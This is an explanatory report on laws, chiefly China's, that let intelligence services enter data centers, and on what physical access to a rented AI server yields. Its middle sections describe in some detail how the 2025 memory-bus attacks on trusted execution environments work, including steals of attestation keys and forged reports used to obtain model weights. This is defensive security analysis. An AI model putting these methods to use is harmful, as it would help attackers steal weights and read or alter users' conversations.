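# Laws that compel data-center operators to give intelligence services physical access

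## Whose law applies to a server rented abroad

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power, cooling, network cables and guards they need. Companies that offer AI models to the public need many of these computers, and often rent them, or space for them, abroad. The country where the building stands, called the host state, makes law for the people and companies on its territory. In some countries, that law lets intelligence or security services enter a data center, install equipment there, or require the staff to help them and keep silent about it. Access that a law or order requires a company to give is called compelled access.

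An AI company worries mainly about two things on its servers, the model weights and the text that users exchange with the model. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Someone with physical access to a server may be able to get both by tampering with it, which means changing or adding to its hardware or its firmware (the built-in software that starts a machine and runs its parts). Whether a host state can use the law to bring about such tampering depends first on who controls physical access to the server.

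### Who can open the rack

The company whose name is on an AI service often does not own the data center or the machines the service runs on. *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes how the power, the building, the machines and the cables can each have a different owner. A technology company may own a whole site, rent an empty building and fill it with its own machines, or rent computing that another firm owns and runs. Meta did the last of these in March 2026, when it agreed to take $12 billion worth of computing from the cloud company Nebius. At a site under construction in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

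Renting a server abroad can involve many parties, as this invented case shows. Tern, a Canadian company, wants to offer its chatbot in a distant host state and needs an inference cluster, a group of servers that run a finished model rather than train a new one. A local firm runs a data center on land that it leases from the port authority. An American cloud provider rents one hall there and has filled it with 120 racks, the tall metal frames that hold servers. Tern rents the servers from the cloud provider. A technician from a maintenance contractor replaces parts when they fail, and nobody from Tern has ever been inside the data center.

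Tern is the tenant. The local firm and the cloud provider are both operators, because the firm runs the building, the provider runs the servers, and each has a say in who gets in. The port authority probably has no key to the hall, though landlords often keep some right to inspect. The contractor's technician has no standing right to be there, but he is the one who opens the machines.

If Tern had brought its own servers, it would have more control over the doors, but that control would still be limited. Firms that rent out space for other people's machines offer anything from a single rack to a cage (a fenced area with a lock) or a private suite, and some customers of CoreSite, an American operator, occupy an entire floor or more. Equinix, another large operator, publishes detailed access rules in its *Physical Security for Installs and Deployments*. By default, a private cage uses Equinix's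 own door system. A customer may add devices, but these cannot open the door independently or override Equinix's system, and a customer who adds a card reader must give Equinix two cards for it. A customer may also ask Equinix to remove its devices and run the cage on the customer's system alone. Even then, Equinix keeps the right to enter in an emergency, and presumably its on-site staff first decide what counts as one. In shared rooms, customers cannot install their own access controls on a cabinet.

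Some customers pay for extra precautions. Equinix offers a two-person rule, under which the door opens only if two people with access present their credentials within a set time, and customers can ask to install their own cameras in their space. These measures are sensible against a thief or a rogue employee, but they do much less against two employees following a lawful order, because the operator administers the two-person rule and approves the cameras.

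Routine maintenance also gives the operator's staff access to a tenant's equipment. Equinix does not grant this access on its own initiative, but according to its *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2023* (2023), a customer's request for technicians to do a job automatically authorizes them to reach the equipment. A tenant overseas will make such requests often. Locks are not much of a barrier either. An expert quoted by the trade magazine DatacenterDynamics warned that people do pick locks and force cages, and that the operator's team should step in if someone opens a rack while the tenant's staff are out of the building. The tenant therefore relies on the operator to notice intruders, and this does not protect the tenant when the operator has let them in.

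Tern's actual position is weaker than any of this because it rents machines rather than space. The cloud provider's staff control both the racks and the software that manages them. The operator is also not always the company whose brand the tenant knows. Customers of Amazon's cloud region in Beijing accept service terms from a local company, Sinnet, which may apply patches and carry out other maintenance. Sinnet promises only reasonable efforts to give notice of scheduled work, and makes no such promise for emergencies.

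### Why the law of the place comes first

Under the territorial principle of international law, a state may exercise jurisdiction over what happens on its territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is the usual basis for claims over data centers. The principle is little disputed. In 2021 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that states exercise jurisdiction over the information and communications infrastructure within their territory, for example by setting policy and law and by protecting the infrastructure from threats. Searching a server hall is quite different from protecting it, but relies on the same jurisdiction. States reaffirmed the group's report in the final report of a UN working group that ran until 2025.

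Tern's contract does not change this, because neither company can use a contract to release the other from the public law of the place where the building stands. Operators usually say so in their terms. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises in its standard customer agreement (as updated in June 2026) not to access customers' content or disclose it to any government, except as necessary to comply with the law or a binding order. It also promises to notify the customer of such an order, unless doing so would break the law or the order.

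AWS's promise of notice in that agreement covers orders to access, disclose or move content. It arguably doesn't cover an order to let people into a data hall if the order doesn't mention anyone's content. If AWS did break its promise, the customer would recover little. The agreement excludes liability for the value of the customer's content, which for an AI company would presumably include the weights, and it generally caps other claims at the previous twelve months' fees for the service concerned. A tenant of Tern's size might negotiate better terms, but it could not remove the exception for legal requirements, because the operator has no power to waive them.

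### The operator's home state

Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad, so an American cloud provider in Tern's host state is also subject to American jurisdiction. Richardson and colleagues call operators "jurisdictional hooks" for this reason. In their dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States, American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% of the value among projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects and 5% of the value. These figures are rough because the researchers stopped collecting data in 2024, used investment as a stand-in for computing power, and could not identify any operator for about half of the projects. They also think they undercounted the Chinese share.

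The same researchers point out that both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to answer government requests for data wherever it is stored. The best known is the American CLOUD Act of 2018. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) reports on a guide that graded seven of the largest cloud providers on control; none of them had a way around that law. A company's home country can also make other demands. On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build AI data centers in other countries, but according to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026), he gave no details of enforcement and had not yet told his own officials.

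A home state can order its company to send data home or to stop serving a customer, but it cannot lawfully send its own officers into a building in another country without that country's consent. The host state can send its officers there immediately. Richardson and colleagues make the general point that a claim of jurisdiction is not the same as control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. For physical access, the host state starts with a large advantage in enforcement power.

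The largest current example is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026. The Emirati company G42 is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to an official statement in Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*. It is the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus that G42 will build and several American companies will help operate, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). "Operate" could mean running the servers, the building or both, and the difference determines whose employees control physical access. The American partners are accountable to the U.S. government for what they do there. G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, as Reuters' *UAE revises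 AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) notes. Because of his two roles, a formal order may matter less there than in Tern's case, where the builder has no ties to the state, though the roles are not evidence of any plan to misuse the site.

### Data orders, interception and physical access

Discussions of government access tend to run together three powers that do different things to a tenant.

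A data order obliges a company to hand over information it holds, such as account records, stored files or logs of what users asked. The company sends a copy, so nobody needs to go near the server, which works afterwards as it did before. The CLOUD Act concerns orders of this kind, as does much of the public argument about which country's cloud to trust.

Interception means copying traffic as it crosses a network. In a data center, the natural place to do this is the meet-me room, where, according to the British security authority NPSA, telecoms companies physically connect and exchange traffic. That room is separate from the tenants' racks. If Tern encrypts its connections properly, anyone intercepting traffic there learns who is communicating with the cluster, when and how much, but not the content.

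Physical access means that a person at the machine can open it, plug something in or swap a part. Of the three, only this allows tampering. However, a cloud provider can often change a server's firmware over its own management network without anyone entering the hall. An order to do that gives the state much the same control over the machine, so it makes sense to group it with physical access.

A data order or an interception warrant can bring agents into the building, even where the legal boundaries are clear on paper. If an agency orders the local firm in Tern's case to produce the chatbot's logs, the firm cannot comply because it has no password to the servers, so the agency may decide to come and take the disks. Interception may need a device in the meet-me room, which somebody has to install and service. In both situations, officers or their contractors are lawfully inside the building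 and close to the racks. NPSA lists eight points about meet-me rooms that operators should discuss with customers, and the first is access control, including for contractors. A warrant for traffic does not by itself authorize anyone to open a server, but another law might, and people outside might not find out if it happened.

The tenant is also much more likely to notice some of these visits than others. If agents remove a disk, a server fails and Tern's engineers see it within minutes. Skilled tampering would look like a short maintenance outage or cause no visible disruption.

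### Five questions to put to any such law

Suppose two officers arrive at Tern's hall at night, show the shift manager a letter, and ask for three hours alone with one rack. What happens next depends on the law behind the letter, and five questions cover most of what matters in that law.

Laws differ in whom they bind. A statute that covers only licensed telecoms companies might not apply to the local firm, which only rents out space. One that covers every organization and citizen applies to the firm, the cloud provider, the contractor and the shift manager personally. The officers need only one person who can open the door, so Tern is about as safe as the least resistant person with access.

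Laws also differ in what they let agents demand. Some give agents a power to enter the premises, inspect them and perhaps take them over for a time. Others impose a duty to assist, which can be as narrow as handing over a named record or so loosely worded that the agency largely decides what counts as help. A few require equipment that stays in the building and gives the state standing access, without a new request for each use.

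The person who approves the demand could be a judge, a minister, the head of the agency or the officer holding the letter. A judge can refuse, and an application to a court leaves a record that someone may read later. If the officers can authorize themselves, the only check on the demand is the data center's shift manager.

A secrecy duty, a legal ban on revealing that a demand was made or met, stops the operator from telling its tenant, Tern. If Tern knew, it could shut the rack down, change its encryption keys and have the machine taken apart before trusting it again. A notice clause like the one AWS offers doesn't help, because it doesn't apply where notice would be unlawful. The shift manager writes "maintenance" in the log, and Tern, unaware of the access, keeps serving users from the same rack.

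A company with valuable foreign tenants might well accept a modest fine for refusing access, or go to court first if the law allows a challenge before it has to comply. But a prison term would fall on a person, in this case a night-shift employee who has never heard of Tern. Refusal may also have consequences that aren't in the statute, because the local firm knows it will still need the authorities to grant its port lease, grid connection and permits next year.

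## What physical access to an AI server yields, and what protects it

The two officers in Tern's hall asked for three hours alone with one rack. They might be after the model weights, the text that users exchange with the chatbot, or control over the chatbot's answers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, focuses on the weights because they are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing, and because a thief can abuse a stolen model almost without restraint. User text matters more to an agency that is looking for particular people. Control over answers gets less attention, but it would let an agency make the chatbot give faulty code to a chosen customer, for example, without copying the weights or any user text.

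### Four kinds of access

On an ordinary server, whoever administers the machine can read its memory. An agent with an administrator's help could therefore copy the AI model's weights onto a drive during a brief visit. Copying a one-terabyte model to a drive that writes one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes. The visit would yield much less user data, because the server holds only the conversations in progress and whatever logs it keeps. Altering firmware may also take only minutes, and the change would keep working after the agent left, putting later conversations and answers at risk.

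If the agency takes away a disk or a whole server, it can examine it in its own laboratory for as long as it likes. If Tern encrypted the disk and stored the key elsewhere, the agency cannot read it, and ordinary memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. If the key was on the same machine, the agency gets the weights and any stored logs. It gets no new conversations and cannot affect the chatbot's answers unless it alters the machine and returns it, and a careful tenant would not reuse a server that had been missing for a week.

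Equipment left in place usually has to stay for weeks or months to be worth the trouble. It suits an agency that wants user data, because a one-time copy would miss later conversations. A device inside the server could in principle also change the answers by altering data on its way to the processor. Installing the device takes one visit and probably a restart. The interception equipment that Russian law requires also stays in place, but on the network, outside the servers.

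If the cloud provider's staff keep helping, the agency may not need to visit at all, because the provider can change firmware remotely. Staff can also explain away any outage. The weights, the conversations and the answers are all at risk for as long as the staff cooperate.

### What a processor can hide from its owner

All of this assumes that the people who run a server can read what it is processing. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature meant to prevent that. The processor isolates a workload and encrypts what the workload writes to memory, using keys that the cloud provider's software never holds. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program, and its TDX protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a server with others). AMD's counterpart to TDX is SEV-SNP.

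AI models run mostly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and NVIDIA has extended this kind of protection to its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The protection also requires the server's main processor to be an Intel chip with TDX or an AMD chip with SEV, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.

Tern, in Canada, can check that the protection is switched on through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what hardware and software a remote user is dealing with. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the main processor and the GPU each produce a report, and how the GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain passes verification. In the set-up that NVIDIA recommends, the model reaches the server encrypted, and a separate key service sends the decryption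 key only after attestation succeeds. Tern could run that key service in Canada. The loss of speed is modest, since NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* puts performance at up to 98% of an unprotected system's.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on this kind of protection. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a processor and its memory to watch or change the traffic. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, announced Battering RAM. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and then TEE.fail (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of server memory.

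| Attack | Protection attacked | Memory | Cost of equipment | Access required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Secrets from protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system's kernel | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD-protected virtual machine |

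Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. An intelligence agency could always have paid that, so the more important finding for Tern is that TEE.fail works on DDR5, the memory recent servers use. The attack is also quick. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relays a report that calls it a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives about 15 minutes, and under 45 for WireTap. The figures probably count different steps, but they all fit within the officers' three hours. Installing the board requires shutting the server down, which Tern would see as an outage.

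*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text as long as the key stays the same. Suppose one location in memory holds either "yes" or "no", and an observer sees it switch between two encrypted strings. Once she learns which string means "yes", she can read that location from then on without learning the key.

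WireTap and TEE.fail use this to build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their meaning. The method works for data that can take only a few values, such as the data handled in some steps of making a digital signature. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key by watching a processor sign one attestation report. Battering RAM instead interferes with the traffic, making several addresses lead to the same place in memory so that data the processor is supposed to keep separate end up together.

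Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers resisted these attacks by varying the encryption at every write. But they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel dropped the variation in its server chips to protect up to a terabyte. Intel has told the researchers that no update can change this on existing processors. Some of its chips have an optional mode, described in a technical paper by Intel (2026), that stores a check value with each line of memory and detects any alteration. That should make active interference harder, but it can't detect a board that only reads memory traffic without altering it.

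TEE.fail also requires control of the kernel (the innermost part of the operating system), which most burglars could not get. The researchers needed it because their board could monitor only one of the server's many memory channels, and they had to steer the right data onto that channel. Tern's cloud provider already runs the kernel, so its staff could give agents that control as well as physical access. If Tern owned the servers and ran its own software on them, agents would have to break into its operating system as well as reach the hardware.

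### How a false machine passes as genuine

The attestation key is usually the most valuable thing an attacker can read from memory. Whoever holds it can sign a report for a machine whose protection is switched off, and the report will still pass verification. According to the post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail team signed a report full of nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level.

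NVIDIA's GPUs sign their own attestation reports, and TEE.fail gets around these without stealing a GPU's key. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) explains that the reports aren't tied to a particular virtual machine, so an attacker can borrow a valid one from another GPU and present it with the forged Intel report. Chuang and colleagues did this with the front end of a language-model service, which passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

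Tern is vulnerable through the key service in Canada. A machine in the agency's laboratory sends the service a forged report, which the service accepts as valid, and it sends back the key to the weights. If the agency also has the encrypted files from Tern's disks, it can decrypt the model. If the cloud provider redirects users' connections to the same machine, the agency can read their conversations and change the answers. The agency doesn't need to open Tern's servers to do this, because it can take the stolen Intel key from any suitable server it has bought.

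Some attestation secrets can be extracted with software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) did this with the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Milan is an older generation, but some cloud providers still rent it out, and their staff could in principle run such an attack remotely.

### The chipmakers' position

Neither Intel nor AMD treats the memory-bus attacks as a flaw to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. There is no sign that either company changed its position in 2026. As of April, AMD had not revised its bulletin and Intel's technical paper still described the same encryption method. In September, Sakurai wrote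 that waiting for robust hardware fixes was "not realistic as of 2026".

The exclusion of physical attacks makes sense if the customer can trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, and they advise that users "must ensure they trust their cloud". But many customers use TEEs precisely so that they don't have to trust it. Public descriptions do not always make the exclusion clear. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* quotes a post by Anthropic saying that the enclave "includes protections against physical attacks", and criticizes Microsoft's marketing for never mentioning the exclusion. Such claims of protection can be partly true, since encrypted memory helps against someone who steals a server and examines it later, which is the use Cloudflare describes. Compelled access is harder to protect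 against, because the operator that is supposed to keep attackers away from the machine may be legally required to let them in.

NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin racks encrypt every connection between their chips, according to VentureBeat. That is an improvement, but the memory traffic in the 2025 attacks was encrypted too. How well the encryption protects data depends largely on whether identical data still produce identical ciphertext.

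### GPU memory and other gaps in the evidence

None of the three attacks reads a GPU's memory directly, though the weights sit there while the model runs. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights as plaintext in the memory of both Hopper and Blackwell chips, because the chip controls which programs may read the memory but does not encrypt it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Blackwell's B100 does encrypt its memory, but the researchers could not test one because no cloud offered a B100 in protected mode at the time. *CloakLM* is the later paper, and it seems safer to assume that the weights are unencrypted.

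The 2025 attacks don't show how hard it would be to reach them, because a GPU of this kind has its memory inside the same package as the processor, with no slot where an interposer would fit. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), NVIDIA's threat model excludes probing of that memory, so the company does not promise that a well-equipped laboratory would fail.

The researchers also didn't copy a large model through an interposer. Their dictionary method works for keys, but a block of weights can take too many different values for it. They also didn't have to hide and could restart a machine whenever they liked, while an agency in Tern's hall would be working on a live server whose owner watches for outages. The attacks therefore make the forged machine a more plausible route to the weights than a device that slowly reads them out.

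### Protections, and whom they depend on

Several common protections depend on honest local staff. Under compelled access, honest staff would have to be willing to refuse, or at least report, a demand that the law may require them to obey and keep secret.

A locked cage depends on such people almost completely, given the operator's right of emergency entry.

If the operator agreed, Tern could post its own guards, who would be local staff with a different employer. They could not lawfully turn away officers with a valid order, and might have to help them and keep silent. They would be useful mainly as witnesses who might phone Canada before anyone ordered them not to. Guards flown in from Canada would have fewer local ties, but the officers would have just as much power over them while they were there.

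A tamper-evident seal is a label or fitting that breaks visibly when someone opens the server's case. It can work even if local staff are dishonest, provided Tern sends its own engineer to inspect it. She would compare each seal with photographs taken at installation, but would have to trust that the agency couldn't make a good copy. She might not visit until months after the officers did. Ordinary repairs also break seals, and Tern would depend on the operator to explain why a seal was broken. Since Tern rents its servers, it may have no right to seal them.

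Cameras can send their footage abroad as they record, so that nobody in the building can delete it later. Local staff still control the power, the network connection and what is in front of the lens. If the footage cuts out for an hour, Tern at least knows to ask why, although the staff will probably cite maintenance again.

The most direct response to TEE.fail is proof of a machine's location. The operator signs a certificate identifying a processor as its own by the processor's unique number. Intel is developing a version called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) is a draft specification for it. Sakurai compares Intel's version with several others. AMD has a key that ties a report to a particular cloud provider, and a proposal called Data Center Execution Assurance adds evidence from a separate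 security chip. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, and members may have to witness a machine in person and vote before it is listed. Sakurai's own design lets any organization sign for its processors from any of the main manufacturers.

These schemes would stop the machine in the agency's laboratory, because its number isn't on the operator's list and a key stolen from one processor doesn't match the number of another. They would not stop an attack on a listed server in the operator's hall. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's machines, and makes the organization responsible for keeping them out. If the operator lets the officers in, the certificate remains accurate, so Tern can't learn of the attack from it. Still, the agency now has to open one of Tern's servers and risk an outage that Tern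 can see, instead of working on a server of its own.

Keeping the keys abroad depends least on local staff. It makes a stolen disk useless and lets Tern decide, each time a server restarts, whether to give it the weights again. The protection is weaker while the server is running, because the key or the decrypted weights must be on the machine. It also fails if the key service accepts a forged report. Tern would do best to combine the two methods by approving individual processors, as Chuang and colleagues suggest, and withholding the key after any unexplained outage until its own engineer has inspected the server. That could leave 120 racks idle until one engineer flies in, and a company with paying users would be tempted to skip the inspection.

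### RAND's security levels

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker, and RAND's 2024 report provides a common scale. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimates which attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, could carry out each. It also defines five security levels, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, explains that a level 1 system can fend off amateurs, level 3 concerns criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for a state's priority target.

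RAND's list of attacks, in Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, goes well beyond hacking. It includes direct physical access, planted devices, bribery, extortion, "organizationally approved access" and military takeover. Compelled access looks more like approved access than a break-in, so alarms and locks are of little use against it.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what level 5 would require. It describes the level as security that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. The version updated in June 2026 has 43 controls and a target of reaching that level by 2028 or 2029. It starts with facilities, hardware and workforce because these need years of planning. A later RAND report extends the original levels to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, which can leak through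 a conversation or a visible screen.

The new standard's physical rules would be hard to meet in a rented hall. Its chapter *Security architecture* places systems that need direct access to the weights in separate "weight enclaves" and requires facilities to follow the applicable guidance in ICD 705, the American intelligence community's directive on rooms for secret material. Even if Tern could staff the whole hall with its own people, the host state would still have legal authority over the building. A host state with a capable intelligence service is the kind of attacker level 5 is meant to stop.

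## China: duties to assist and powers to enter premises

Intelligence officers seeking access to a data center in China could choose among several laws. The best known abroad is the National Intelligence Law of 2017, mostly because of a sentence in Article 7 directing organizations and citizens to help the intelligence services. Analysts disagree about what that sentence requires. Two less-discussed articles of the same law let agents enter restricted places, take over buildings and install equipment there. These powers are probably more useful than Article 7 to someone who wants to tamper with a server.

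### The National Intelligence Law, article by article

Article 5 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) lists the agencies that may use the law's powers: the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence. The state security organs are the Ministry of State Security and its local offices, which spy abroad and look for foreign spies at home. Article 2 defines the purpose of all these agencies' work very broadly, including economic and social development as well as security. Obtaining a foreign company's model weights would fairly easily fit that purpose.

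The assistance duty is in Articles 7 and 14. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Murray Scot Tanner, 2017) translates the core of Article 7 as "any organization or citizen shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", followed by the words "according to law". Article 14 lets the agencies demand the help they need. Article 7 also requires people to protect any intelligence secrets they know of, which would stop the shift manager in Tern's hall from phoning Canada.

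Under Article 16, agents on a task who have approval and the right credentials may enter places that restrict access, question people there, and examine or take away files, materials and articles. A data hall clearly restricts access, and a disk or a whole server is presumably an "article". The law doesn't specify which official has to approve the entry.

Article 17 goes further by letting agents requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, or use them ahead of anyone else, when the work requires it. If necessary, they may also set up workplaces, equipment and facilities there. Once the task is complete, they must promptly return what they took or restore it to its original state, pay for its use and compensate the owner for any loss. The law doesn't limit how long a task may last, so equipment installed under Article 17 could give them close to standing access.

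Article 15 allows "technical reconnaissance", roughly meaning covert surveillance by technical means, after strict approval procedures that the law does not describe. Secretly changing a server's firmware would probably count as technical reconnaissance, so the agency might also need that approval. The law does not require it to apply to a court. Article 12 lets the agencies form cooperative relationships with individuals and organizations and entrust work to them. The maintenance contractor's technician could therefore help voluntarily, without any order.

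Articles 28 and 29 set the penalties. If someone obstructs lawful intelligence work, the agency can ask that person's employer to discipline them, or the police or state security organs can issue a warning or detain them for up to 15 days. Leaking secrets about intelligence work carries the same penalties. If either act amounts to a crime, the offender faces prosecution. These penalties are light for an intelligence law, but the threat of 15 days in detention would probably persuade a night-shift employee to let officers in.

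### Why the entry powers matter more for tampering

If a data center's shift manager tells intelligence officers that Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law doesn't oblige him to do anything, they can still enter the hall and take a disk under Article 16. If they want more time, or want to leave a device behind, their agency can requisition the hall under Article 17. They only need him to stay out of the way, and blocking the door would surely be obstruction, which Article 28 punishes. The extent of his duty to help under Article 7 therefore hardly affects the outcome.

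The operator's lawyer could object that neither article mentions altering a machine, and that leaving a modified server behind is hard to reconcile with a duty to restore the building to its original state. Both arguments are reasonable, but she could make them only if she knew about the modification, and the people who knew would be under a secrecy duty.

The entry powers don't give officers everything they might need. TEE.fail, the 2025 attack on protected memory, required control of the operating system's kernel as well as physical access. A remote change to firmware requires the cloud provider's passwords and someone who knows its systems. A requisition order gives officers neither, so they would need help from the provider's engineers. The duty to assist therefore matters more here than the entry powers, though the Intelligence Law is not the strongest source of that duty.

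### Technical support under the Cybersecurity Law

Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law, which applies to networks in mainland China, requires network operators to give the police and state security organs "technical support and assistance" when these agencies lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes (translation from CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). Older commentary calls this provision Article 28, its number until amendments took effect on January 1, 2026.

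This duty covers fewer people than Article 7 of the Intelligence Law, but it is more specific about the kind of help. The law defines a network operator as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides network services. That certainly includes Tern's cloud provider, and probably the local firm too, if it runs the cabling and switches in the building. It may even include Tern, because it offers a chatbot over a network from servers in Shanghai. If so, Tern could receive a demand for its own logs or keys, which would at least tell it that the state was interested.

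If an operator withholds technical support, the authorities under this law first order it to comply. If it still refuses, or if the case is serious, they fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan (up to about $74,000). They also fine managers and other staff who are directly responsible between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan each. CSET's English translation leaves out the article that sets these penalties, but a Japanese translation by JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, includes it as Article 70. The amending decision, which Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* reproduces in English, did not remove it.

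A large cloud company could easily pay such a fine, so the fines on individual staff and the risk to its permits probably matter more to it. The article doesn't distinguish between handing over a log file and loading altered firmware onto a tenant's server, and "technical support" could cover either. An operator could argue that altering a server is not support for a lawful investigation, but the law has no clear procedure for raising that objection before complying.

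### Entry and inspection under the Counter-Espionage Law

The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), whose current version took effect on July 1, 2023, sets out more of the procedure. It deals with catching spies in China rather than spying abroad, but several of its powers would give officers physical access to servers.

| Provision | Power | What must justify it | Who approves |
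|---|---|---|---|
| Article 25 | Examine electronic equipment, facilities and programs | A counter-espionage task | Head of a state security office at city level or above |
| Article 26 | Consult and take documents, data, materials and articles | A counter-espionage task | The same |
| Article 28 | Search people and inspect articles and premises | Suspected involvement in espionage | The same |
| Article 43 | Enter premises | An official task | Nobody for ordinary premises; an unnamed authority for restricted ones |
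| Article 44 | Requisition buildings and install equipment | The needs of counter-espionage work | Not named |

Article 25 gives officers the most direct access to a rack of servers. They need a task, their work certificates and the signature of the local head of their own service, but they don't have to suspect the equipment's owner of anything. If they find a danger to national security, they can order the owner to fix it, and can seal or seize the equipment if the danger remains. An officer could therefore lawfully ask to look inside one of Tern's servers, and take it away if he found a danger that nobody fixed.

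Articles 43 and 44 of the Counter-Espionage Law give state security officers nearly the same entry and requisition powers as the Intelligence Law. The wording on installing equipment is also close, including the duty to restore the place afterwards. An agency could therefore present a visit as either counter-espionage or intelligence work and get much the same access.

These counter-espionage powers extend beyond ordinary spying cases. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), an American government body, warned companies that the 2023 revision widened the definition of espionage. Besides state secrets and intelligence, it now covers any material that touches on national security interests, which the law doesn't define. If a user in Shanghai pasted an internal government document into Tern's chatbot, officers might treat the server as relevant to a case. Under Article 70,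 the law's provisions also apply when state security organs or the police deal with other threats to national security.

The law contains safeguards that the Intelligence Law lacks. At least two officers must carry out any search, inspection or seizure, and they must show their certificates and other legal documents. The people concerned sign the record. When officers gather important evidence through a search or seizure, they must film the whole process and keep the recording. An operator can ask for a review of a penalty or compulsory measure within 60 days and, if it disagrees with the result, go to court within another 15 days.

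These rules would help an operator that wanted to challenge a seizure, but they do little for Tern. The agency keeps the recording, and the shift manager signs the record. The deadlines run from a decision the operator has received, and the law gives the operator no way to delay an entry while a complaint is pending. Nothing requires the agency to notify the tenant whose equipment it examined.

The assistance duties also overlap. Article 8 requires every citizen and organization to support counter-espionage work and keep its secrets. Article 32 forbids people to refuse information or evidence when officers investigate espionage. Article 41 applies specifically to telecoms and internet service providers, which must give "necessary support and assistance". If a provider doesn't comply, the authorities order it to do so and issue a warning or public criticism. If it still refuses, they penalize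 it under other laws. Obstructing officers or revealing secrets about their work can bring up to 10 days' detention and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,400), even if the act is not a crime.

### Police inspections since October 2026

Separately, the ordinary police visit data centers to check whether companies meet their legal duties on cybersecurity. New rules for these checks took effect on October 1, 2026. *Measures for Monitoring Inspections by Public Security Authorities of Cyberspace Security* (Mok, 2026) summarizes their scope as inspections of network operators, data processors and processors of personal information. The 2018 rules they replaced already allowed police to inspect data centers, enter machine rooms, question managers and copy relevant information (Library of Congress, 2018).

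The new measures mainly widen the range of companies and subjects that police may inspect. ChinaTechNews' *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that they cover eight categories of organization and that police may now check matters such as algorithm safety and the logs of international users. The Ministry of Public Security's draft for comment, *公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法（征求意见稿）*, explicitly names data centers. It also lists those who build and maintain networks, which would include Tern's maintenance contractor, and anyone else whom the police may lawfully inspect.

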